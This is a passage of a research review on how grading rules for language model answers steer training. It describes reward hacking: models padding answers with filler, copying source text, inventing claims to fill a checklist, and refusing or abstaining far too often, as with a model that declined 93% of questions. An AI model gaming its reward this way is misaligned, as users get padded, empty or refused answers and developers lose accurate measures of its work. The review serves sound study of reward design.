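| 0.5 | 0.33 | Include | Omit | Include | Include |
| 1 | 0.50 | Include | Omit | Include | Omit |
| 9 | 0.90 | Omit | Omit | Include | Omit |

A penalty of 0.5 works with judge A, but with judge B it lets a model raise its expected score by fabricating. Increasing the penalty to 9 fixes this for judge B, but with judge A even supported claims would then lower the model's expected score.

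### When one rejection fails the answer

Many graders don't add up points for claims. If the score is the share of claims accepted, a new claim raises the expected score only if its chance of acceptance is above the average for the claims already in the answer. Ten claims that each have a 0.95 chance of acceptance give an expected score of 0.95, and adding two with a 0.70 chance lowers it to about 0.91.

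The loss is much larger under the all-or-nothing rule. If the verdicts are independent, an answer with $n$ claims passes with probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Ten claims that each have a 0.95 chance of passing will all pass with probability 0.60. Adding two more at 0.70 lowers that to 0.29, so a model rewarded only for passing should drop those two. It should also drop most of the others, since five claims at 0.95 all pass with probability 0.77 and a single one passes with probability 0.95. These figures assume the claims are independent, but even without that assumption, adding a claim can never make an answer more likely to pass.

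In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with this kind of reward. It was 1 if their AI judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence and 0 otherwise. They note that it penalises unsupported content but not missing content. They added a penalty for very short answers because one model's answers shrank sharply early in training.

Strict grading can therefore encourage different habits depending on how the grader combines its verdicts. If each accepted claim adds a point, a model scores well by copying many sentences from the source, since each is almost certain to pass. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a copied sentence adds a little risk and no extra points, so the safest answer is short.

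### Paying for coverage

A developer can counter this by also paying for coverage. Wang and colleagues gave each question a checklist of required and optional points. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer, and optional points add up to 0.2 once the answer has all the required ones. In one version, the reward was

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.5\,C$$

where $G$ is 1 if the whole answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, and $C$ is coverage.

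Suppose a question has four required points and no optional ones. The ten safe claims cover two of the points, and the two riskier claims cover the other two. The short answer then has an expected reward of 0.50 and the long one 0.55, so the model should include the riskier claims.

The result changes if the riskier claims matter less. With twelve required points, one for each claim, the short answer scores 0.63 and the long one 0.55. Rewarding coverage therefore reverses the incentive only when the riskier claims contain enough of the required points. This condition seems sensible, since users have little need for risky claims that don't help answer their question.

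Multiplying $G$ by $C$ instead of adding them also weakens the effect, because a single rejection then cancels the credit for coverage. In the example with four required points, the short answer scores 0.239 and the long one 0.235, so the model does slightly better by leaving out the riskier claims.

A general bonus for detail may be too small to matter. Another reward that Wang and colleagues tested added $0.1\log(1+F)$ to $G$, where $F$ is the number of supported sentences. If each claim is one sentence, going from ten claims to twelve adds less than 0.02, while the lower chance of passing lowers the expected reward by about 0.31.

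Adding the two rewards also encourages less certain claims in long answers, because a long answer will probably fail anyway. If an answer makes forty claims that each have a 0.95 chance of passing, the chance that they all pass is 0.13, and adding two claims at 0.70 lowers it by only 0.07. If those two claims cover two of twelve required points, they are worth including, although they weren't in the ten-claim answer. The model could even gain by inventing something to fill a gap in the checklist, since the judge is told to check whether the answer covers a point separately from whether the source supports it.

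### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The best-known argument about these incentives concerns factual questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, where $c = 0$, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for these scores end up encouraging guesses.

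In a review of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The latest version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

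Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the grader will score it. The prompt states a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, while "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) This reverses the inclusion threshold calculation, since the developer chooses the confidence required to answer and derives the penalty from it. An equivalent rule gives $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Stating the rule lets the same model guess in an exam and abstain when mistakes are heavily penalized.

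They tested how this would affect a developer's choices, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this precaution lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The same reversal happened with the other three models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a method that reduced errors.

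The argument doesn't apply directly to grading against a source, because "I don't know" fails a factual question but passes a faithfulness check, since it contains no unsupported claim. So although both methods give only a pass or a fail, right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, while all-or-nothing grading of support rewards saying less.

A stated threshold would also need to specify where the line between faithful inference and fabrication is. If a prompt asks for 90% confidence, a model summarising Greg and Betsy's chat could apply that figure to whether Johnny is their son, whether the messages establish that he is, or whether the grader will accept the claim. These probabilities may differ, and only the grader's decision determines the score.

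Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves no room for a hedge such as "I would guess". In the earlier version, they also count a long answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, although they think it would be natural to measure degrees of error.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

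Under the proposal, models can score higher by abstaining, but they may not abstain often enough. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering.

Smaller models responded even less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, though there was little room for it to rise. Without the instruction, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points. A model that abstains often may therefore be reacting to the wording and not the penalty.

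Moon also told the models how likely their own answers were to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Their decisions still barely changed. A program that applied the threshold to a corrected version of the models' own confidence answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. The models therefore had some useful information about their own accuracy that their decisions didn't reflect. But the correction didn't always transfer between sets of questions, and in one case it led to a worse score than always abstaining.

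Mathematically equivalent rules can also have different effects. *I-CALM* (2026) put the rewards and penalties in the prompt of an unchanged model. According to Moon, it found that models were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told eleven leading models that a wrong answer could lose them as many as 100 points, which implies a threshold of 0.99. Moon reports that the penalties only partly changed abstention.

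These mostly test whether models follow instructions. In training, a model doesn't need to understand the rule, because the reward itself makes some answers more likely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for "I don't know" during training controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

Training can also lose information about the penalty's size, as He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and the other four abstain. The wrong answers get a reward of $-c$ and the abstentions get 0, but GRPO converts these to −1 and +1, whatever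 the size of $c$. The penalty's size affects the result only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep training stable. A single model then learned to abstain more when the prompt set a higher target, but at a target of 90%, only about 81% of its answers were correct.

An all-or-nothing grade also has only two values, so under GRPO a heavier penalty for failing would have no effect unless the reward included something else. A total over many claims can take many values, and GRPO's division preserves their relative sizes, so the penalty for each claim would still matter.

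### What the predictions assume

The arithmetic suggests that strict grading should make models terse or extractive, or lead them to hedge, and that lenient grading should make them overreach. Both predictions assume that the model can tell which claims the grader will probably accept. A habit tied to the wording of a claim would be enough, without calculating a probability. But the model may be unable to distinguish a good guess, such as "their son" for Johnny, from a weak one, such as "their daughter" for Peyton. If the grader accepts 60% of such guesses, the model should include all of them when $c = 1$ and none when $c = 9$. A model that can't predict the verdicts well may therefore still respond to the penalty, but crudely. It would have no basis for choosing between claims only if verdicts were unrelated to anything it could detect.

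The predictions also depend on training finding the easiest way to raise the score. GRPO can prevent this by removing the size of the penalty, and a very strict grader can prevent it by failing nearly everything. If an answer has a 2% chance of passing and the algorithm samples eight, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The model could also raise its score by reading the source carefully, which would increase the chance of acceptance that the calculations treat as fixed. Deleting a doubtful claim is probably easier to learn, but a developer would have to check whether the model had learned that or more careful reading.

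The strict prediction also requires that nothing else reward content. A checklist, a minimum length, a judge who prefers fuller answers, or a penalty for moving too far from the original model could each make it fail. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Expressing uncertainty therefore always scores at least as well as answering. Yet after training, the model abstained on only 55% of the questions in one set and 28% in another. Training also penalized drifting from the original model, which may be part of the reason.

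The lenient prediction requires the opposite condition, that extra claims raise the score. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a lenient grader would pass both a summary that says "their son Johnny" and one that says only "Johnny", so the model would gain nothing by adding the guess. Overreach raises the score when each accepted claim earns points, when guesses fill gaps in a checklist, or when another judge rewards answers that sound more complete. Even then, a second check that catches bad guesses could remove the advantage.

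## What models did when trained under strict and lenient grading

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues tested these incentives by training two small open models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with five different rewards. They kept everything else the same, including the 4,000 training questions, half of which came with a document to answer from.

One reward was the all-or-nothing grade for support, and another was checklist coverage alone. Two others mixed support and coverage, one in equal parts and one with a small bonus for beating the untrained model's answer in a side-by-side comparison. The last left out the checklist and added small general bonuses to the support reward, for detail and for winning the comparison.

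On average over four benchmarks, rewarding support alone raised the share of Qwen's answers that were fully supported from 21.4% to 41.2%, but cut coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 0.546, but cut the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%. DeepSeek changed in the same directions. The support reward raised its share of fully supported answers from 21% to about 50% and cut coverage from 0.364 to about 0.2. The coverage reward raised coverage to 0.528 and cut the share of fully supported answers to 15%. The mixture that included the comparison improved both measures for both models. Qwen reached 27.3% fully supported answers and 0.499 coverage, and DeepSeek reached 38.2% and 0.461.

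Qwen's average coverage fell with the support reward, but the reward probably didn't cause most of the drop. About 70% of the drop came from one of the four benchmarks, in which models write biographies from memory. Qwen's coverage there fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with the support reward, but it fell about as far with every other reward, including the one for coverage.

FACTS Grounding is a better test of answering from a source, because every question comes with a long document. The table averages the verdicts of the two AI judges.

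| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims per answer | DeepSeek: fully supported | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 | 37% | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 | 76% | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| Support and general bonuses | 71% | 0.55 | 8.9 | 65% | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| Support and coverage | 61% | 0.72 | 13.8 | 78% | 0.73 | 16.5 |
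| Support, coverage and comparison | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 | 77% | 0.70 | 13.7 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 | 29% | 0.86 | 32.2 |

With the support reward, both models made less than half as many claims as before and left out more of what the question needed. Both mixtures raised support and coverage above the untrained level, so the models didn't have to give up coverage to improve support. The DeepSeek model had slightly more fully supported answers with the equal mixture than with support alone, and it covered far more of the checklist. When trained on support alone, it had evidently been leaving out points that it could have supported.

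DeepSeek's scores for the support reward and the reward with general bonuses seem to be swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results. The conclusion holds either way, because the equal mixture beat both on FACTS Grounding. A larger concern is that the judges in the final test followed the same instructions as the judge in training, so some of the gain in support may come from learning what such a judge accepts.

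The rewards also affected tasks that have little to do with support. Wang and colleagues had the models write creative pieces, which an AI judge compared with pieces by a fixed model. Qwen won 20.8% of these comparisons before training, 10.8% after training for support alone, 37.6% after training for coverage alone and 29.2% after training with the three-part mixture. On CL-bench, which checks answers against task-specific checklists, Qwen's success rate was 12.6% before training, 9.0% with the support reward and 15.9% with the coverage reward. The DeepSeek model started lower on both tasks and lost more than half of its score after training for support alone. A story has no source to stay faithful to, so the models seem to have learned a general caution that they applied even where it didn't help.

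### Shorter answers

The best-documented effect of rewarding models only for supported claims is shorter answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier experiment by much the same team as *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. A long answer earned 1 point if the judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 points if it gave only the bare minimum.

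The answers became shorter despite that deduction. On FACTS Grounding, the share of MiMo's answers that were fully supported rose from 35% to 82%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The share of individual claims that the source supported also rose, from 85% to 95%, so the model had not improved its score by brevity alone. But MiMo lost more than three supported claims for every unsupported claim it removed. Its average answer went from about 12.1 supported and 2.1 unsupported claims to about 5.9 supported and 0.3 unsupported. For Qwen, the ratio was nearly three to one.

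Some of the lost claims may have been unnecessary. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it had no checklist of the claims a good answer needed. The 2026 results suggest that many mattered, because coverage on FACTS Grounding fell along with the number of claims.

Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In one, a judge compared each new answer with the untrained model's answer and rewarded the more informative one. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The 2025 team suspects that the untrained model's answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short new ones. In the other, the reward rose with the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. Answers became longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared on all three long-answer benchmarks. The later mixtures may have worked better because a checklist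 rewards only the claims the question calls for, while counting rewards any claim.

The same experiment bears on whether it is easier for a model to delete doubtful claims than to get them right. On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 or so training steps, while its rate of right answers barely rose. Accuracy climbed only after the error rate had levelled off, so stopping training early would have produced a model that answered fewer questions without getting many more right.

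Grading rules other than the all-or-nothing rule also produce short answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer from memory and used a separate model to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. The reward was mainly the average of these estimates, so including less reliable claims lowered it.

On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision (the share of claims that were correct) rose from 0.435 to 0.724. Recall, the number of correct facts in an answer relative to a fixed target, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. When the reward instead depended on a checklist of verified facts, recall rose slightly to 0.678 and precision fell slightly to 0.424. With a mixture of the two rewards, recall was 0.681 and precision was 0.552, both higher than the untrained model's.

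On two other benchmarks, LongFact and Factory, training only for truthfulness made the model more precise and slightly raised its recall instead of lowering it. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The untrained model was less precise on Factory than on LongWiki, so the explanation can't be that those two benchmarks left fewer doubtful claims to drop. But an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in only 37% of comparisons on LongFact and 15% on Factory, so the trained model's answers may have lost something that recall doesn't measure.

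A model can also become terse for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one Llama model with each of five published methods. One method, FAITH, produced the highest precision on biographies, but most of its answers were only a few words long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each. They traced this to an early stage of training in which the model imitates short reference answers. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during that stage, before reinforcement learning began, and stayed at 3 afterwards.

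Rewarding a model for supported statements doesn't always shorten its responses. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) scored each sentence of a model's reasoning as 1 if the evidence entailed it, 0 if the evidence left it open and −1 if the evidence contradicted it. They averaged these scores and added a point for a correct final answer. Responses were about as long as those of a model rewarded only for correct final answers, and more of the reasoning agreed with the evidence. An unsupported sentence lowers the average a little but doesn't eliminate the reward, and the point for a correct answer provides an incentive to keep reasoning. The study is weaker evidence about finished answers, since the sentence scores applied to the reasoning that comes before them.

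### More copied answers

Copying is a separate effect from brevity, because a long answer can consist almost entirely of the source's own sentences. Such an answer is hard for a faithfulness grader to reject. For example, a summary of Greg and Betsy's chat could quote "Tuesdays are your days in the kindergarten" and count as supported under any definition, but the reader would have to work out that it is Greg's turn to fetch Johnny.

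Summarization researchers noticed this before chatbots were common. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites Ladhak and colleagues (2022) and Dreyer and colleagues (2023) for the finding that faithfulness measures favour extractive summaries, so apparent gains in faithfulness often come from copying. Roit and colleagues (2023) used entailment as a reward and found that it can make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative. The lesson was to compare systems that copy about equally before concluding that one is more faithful.

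*BLooP* (2026) describes a way to make a model reuse more of the source's wording as it writes, without any training. The summaries became more faithful according to both people and automatic measures, and people found them just as readable. But when a Llama model summarised news articles, the share of the reference summaries' new words (those not in the article) that it also used fell from 4.0% to 2.0%, and the share of new two-word phrases fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. The new wording that remained matched the references slightly more often, so the model was not copying blindly. Because the method changes word choice directly, the result shows that copying can make summaries more faithful but doesn't show that models learn to copy when a grader is strict.

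*Copying Is Not Grounding* gives more direct evidence of that. It reports that when models trained with faithfulness rewards write long answers from retrieved passages, they exploit the rewards by copying, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. It also cites a 2023 study of AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

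Copying the relevant passages may help, however, when a model is still working out its answer. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that reasoning that led to correct answers overlapped more with the key evidence, and less with irrelevant text, than reasoning that led to wrong answers. Its training method therefore rewards overlap with the key evidence and penalizes overlap with the rest. Without the penalty, a model could get full marks for overlap by copying the whole document. The method requires someone to mark the key evidence in advance and, like Li and Ng's, applies to the reasoning, not the finished answer.

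Neither of the large reward comparisons by Wang's team measured how much of an answer was copied word for word from the source, so we can't tell whether the surviving claims were copied sentences or the model's own summaries of several passages. There is a clear reason for models to copy, and some direct evidence that they do, but researchers have published many fewer measurements of copying than of brevity.

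### Refusals and hedges

Researchers have counted refusals far more often than hedges. Unlike a refusal, a hedge such as "Johnny, probably their son" gives the reader the model's conclusion and warns that it may be wrong.

Refusals can rise sharply when training rewards them. Amatya and colleagues tested the published version of KnowRL, a model whose training gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore had the higher expected score whenever the model had less than a two-thirds chance of being right. On 500 hard factual questions, the model declined 93% of the time, up from 10% for the model it started from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves out refusals.

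This outcome depended on the training setup as well as the reward. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own versions, some declined 97% to 100% of the questions. Another, with the same reward but a lower learning rate and an initial stage of supervised training, declined about 0.2%.

Refusing may also depend on the exact wording of the request. In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of requests to write biographies from memory, and MiMo about 20%. In a separate test, the team included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they removed that instruction from every test prompt, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether.

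None of these training experiments reports how often models hedged, though the rewards left room for it. Under the 2025 judge's instructions, disclaimers need no support, so a model could add them at no risk. The instructions don't specify whether "probably their son" is a disclaimer or a factual claim. The team also suspects that the judge sometimes mistook tentative steps in a model's reasoning for firm conclusions, which would penalize hedging. So we don't know whether strict grading produces hedged answers, and it may depend on how the judge treats hedges.

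### Padding and unsupported claims

When a developer rewards longer or more detailed answers, a model can add claims that are true but irrelevant, or claims that it cannot support. A stricter check of support would catch only the unsupported claims.

Early in their work on *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of padding. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A grader that checks claims one by one would score such an answer highly for both accuracy and detail.

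They then compared rewards systematically. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer from memory and checked its claims by web search, so the experiment tested factual correctness, not support from a supplied document. The basic reward was precision, the share of claims that are correct. To this they added a bonus for detail, a bonus for relevance, or both. The relevance bonus went to answers that an AI judge preferred to the untrained model's. The table averages the results over six benchmarks, and the figures in the last column come from another AI judge.

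| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Other claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and small detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and small detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
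| Precision, relevance and large detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the small detail bonus to the precision reward produced 8.3 more correct claims per answer and only 0.4 more claims that the search didn't support, but the judge rated the answers lower. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question, a form of padding.

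The large detail bonus produced 15.2 more correct claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones than the reward for precision and relevance alone. Nearly three in ten of the added claims lacked support, so the model was overreaching as well as padding its answers. Every trained model still made fewer unsupported claims than the untrained one, because precision remained part of the reward.

It may seem odd that rewarding precision alone made these answers more detailed, when similar rewards made other models terse. The formula probably explains it. With $F$ correct claims out of $T$, the reward was

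$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

A single correct claim earns only 0.5, while an answer with 30 correct claims and no errors earns 0.97. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this rewards making more claims at the same precision, even without a detail bonus. The 1 was added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method but didn't see the large gains in precision and detail. They used only about a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added weights, so their run can't refute the original result. Their findings still give reason for caution about the method. They found filler, which they define as correct claims that don't address the prompt, in 36% of this model's biographies, and answers with more filler claims received higher rewards.

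Much of this model's padding was evidently there before training, so the reward didn't necessarily cause it. When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, the precision of the model's biographies fell by about 4 percentage points, while the untrained model's fell by about 7. On general questions, however, the trained model lost about 15 points and the untrained one about 13. The filter was also too harsh, since people who checked a sample of the claims it removed judged only 55% of them irrelevant. To tell whether a reward encourages padding, a developer needs to measure the model before and after training.

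Amatya and colleagues found that the rewards in all five methods favored length, format or brevity over factual correctness. None of the retrained models was substantially more factual than the original on their common tests. They trained each method only once, and some with far less computation than the original teams used, so the results are better evidence that the gains are fragile than that they were never real.

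The coverage reward in *From Refuse to Richness* is a harsher test for overreach because it did not penalize unsupported claims. On FACTS Grounding, the share of Qwen's answers that were fully supported fell from 44% to 25%. But its answers also contained three times as many claims, and a longer answer has more chances to fail, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model had started making things up to fill the checklist.

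If errors are independent, the figures imply that the source supported about 92% of Qwen's claims before training and 95% after it. The average answer would have gone from about 0.8 unsupported claims to 1.4 because answers got longer, even though each claim was slightly more reliable. These estimates are rough, since errors tend to cluster in real answers. But they show that length alone can reduce the share of fully supported answers, so removing the penalty didn't necessarily make individual claims less reliable.

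### Moving only the line

All these experiments changed which qualities earned a reward, such as support, coverage, detail or relevance, but not how much inference the judge accepted as support. The 2025 prompt required the judge to be "extremely strict" and to reject any factual sentence without a clear supporting excerpt, and the 2026 prompt was similar for answers based on a document. A model that wrote "their son" would probably have lost points under every reward that included support. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the same documents under both a strict and a lenient definition of support while keeping the rest of the reward the same.

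The 2025 team came close by trying two judges. Training with Gemini Flash gave worse results than training with GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as stricter and more effective on questions with a source. They give no figures, and the judges may differ as much in how well they find errors as in how much inference they allow.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, in mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with either a strict or a default answer checker, using the same twelve random seeds for both. Accuracy, measured with the default checker, differed by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But in two of the default runs, the model drifted into answers that the strict checker rejected far more often. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so the comparison can't show what happens to reasonable inferences.

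The nearest test is in Yue and Vance (2026), *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two models to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. An AI judge without an answer key estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted the answer if the estimate was above a threshold. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold without changing the points.

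At the lenient default threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only the 35% of answers it was most confident in, and Llama began declining far too many questions on certain subjects. Before training, it could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although it still gave the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to give.

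This change came from very few verdicts. Of the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered only twelve about capitals of former states, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on these twelve answers by hand, while keeping the total number of accepted answers the same as under the answer key. Llama refused 5% of new questions about capitals of former states when the grader had accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it had rejected them all. The overall refusal rate hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the problem.

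No single threshold was best for both models, either. Yue and Vance scored the models on new questions about well-known subjects, with 100 for answering everything correctly and 50 for always declining. As the judge went from its default setting to accepting 50% and then 35% of answers, Llama's score fell from 82 to 74 to 69. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 66 to 70 to 67 (excluding one run that collapsed into constant refusal), so it did best at 50%. Llama answered more questions correctly to begin with, so a judge that accepted only half of its answers had to reject many correct ones.

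If the same holds for inferences from a document, a strict grader that rejects a few phrases like "their son" might teach a model to leave out family relationships in general, even those that the text makes obvious. A lenient grader might teach it to state such relationships on weak evidence, as with Peyton. But Yue and Vance didn't test long answers, and a model can't reply "I don't know" to one phrase in a summary. It would have to omit the phrase, hedge it or copy the original wording, and their results don't show which it would do.

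## Hedged inferences and confident tone

A model that loses marks for "their son" could drop the phrase or write that Johnny is probably their son. The hedged claim is weaker, so it needs less support from the source. A grader may also react to the cautious tone.

### What the wording commits an answer to

"Johnny is their son", "Johnny is probably their son" and "Johnny may be their son" need different amounts of evidence. Let $S$ be the statement without its hedge, and let $T$ be the source plus what its readers know about the world. On a simple account that requires strict entailment for unhedged claims, the three wordings compare as follows.

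| Wording | What the source must do | Johnny as the couple's son | Betsy as a dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | Rule out every alternative, $P(S \mid T) = 1$ | Not supported | Not supported |
| "is probably" | Make it more likely than not, $P(S \mid T) > \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Supported | Not supported |
| "may be" | Leave it possible, $P(S \mid T) > 0$ | Supported | Supported |

The possibility that Johnny is a nephew is a problem only for the flat claim that he is their son. If he turned out to be a nephew, "probably their son" would still have been a fair report of the messages. A grader therefore can't test a hedged claim just by checking whether the statement without the hedge is true. Among ten claims that each have an 80% chance of being true, about two should turn out to be false.

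The last cell of the table looks wrong. Nothing in the chat suggests that Betsy is a dentist, but nothing rules it out, so "Betsy may be a dentist" is literally supported. But a reader who found that sentence in a summary would wrongly assume that something in the chat pointed to dentistry, because a cooperative writer would have no other reason to mention it. A grader who checked only the literal meaning, and not this false implicature, would let a model add anything the source doesn't contradict, as long as it added "may".

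A hedge can also miss the doubtful part of a sentence. In "Greg and Betsy probably can't collect their son Johnny", "probably" applies to whether they can collect him, but "their son" still presents the relationship as fact. Neither "probably" nor negation removes such a presupposition. The grader has to check which claim the hedge modifies.

The cut-off of one half only roughly matches what people mean by "probably". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedging phrase a range of perceived confidence, estimated by several language models, instead of a single number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model rate a sentence's assertiveness from 0 to 1, using a prompt that ranks "likely" as more assertive than "probable". A scale like this would let a grader compare the strength of a hedge with the strength of the evidence,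 although few readers would notice the difference between "likely" and "probable".

A hedge can also understate what the source establishes. Under Zahraei and colleagues' grading instructions, a summary is faithful only if it keeps the claim's "original meaning and epistemic strength intact". The summary "Greg may have to stay late" would fail, since Greg says outright that he needs to.

### Informative and empty hedges

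A hedge is informative if the model uses it more often for weakly supported claims than for well-supported ones. If the model attaches it to everything, the reader learns nothing about any particular claim. One sentence can't show which kind of hedge it contains, so a test needs many claims. Someone removes the hedges, has people judge how well the source supports each bare claim, and then calculates

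$$L = \frac{P(\text{hedged} \mid \text{unsupported})}{P(\text{hedged} \mid \text{supported})}$$

If $L = 1$, the hedges are empty. If $L = 3$, a hedge triples the odds that the bare claim is unsupported.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, collected the numbers for a similar calculation about factual correctness. They asked five open models 142 questions, each in a clear version and in one that left out what the question was about, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so $L$ was about 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. A hedge was therefore some evidence that an answer was wrong, but the absence of one was little reassurance, because about 44% of all the answers were wrong.

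The models also failed to hedge more when they had more reason to. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Sadi and colleagues also counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements, so their coding doesn't separate "probably their son" from "their son".

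Another way to test whether a hedge is informative is to change the source. If a message is added in which Betsy calls Johnny "our son", an informative hedge should disappear. If the exchange about the kindergarten is deleted, "probably" should weaken to "may", or the guess should be dropped. An AI that writes "probably" before every family relationship out of habit would still write it after either change.

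Whether hedges help readers seems to depend on which claims are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner and decided whether to accept its contributions. When the researchers hedged only contributions they knew to be wrong, people accepted fewer of the wrong ones, with no significant change for the right ones. When the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 flagged contributions were right. Acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points for the flagged errors and by 18.4 points for correct contributions overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, and people became no better at telling correct contributions from incorrect ones.

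### Whether to accept a marked inference

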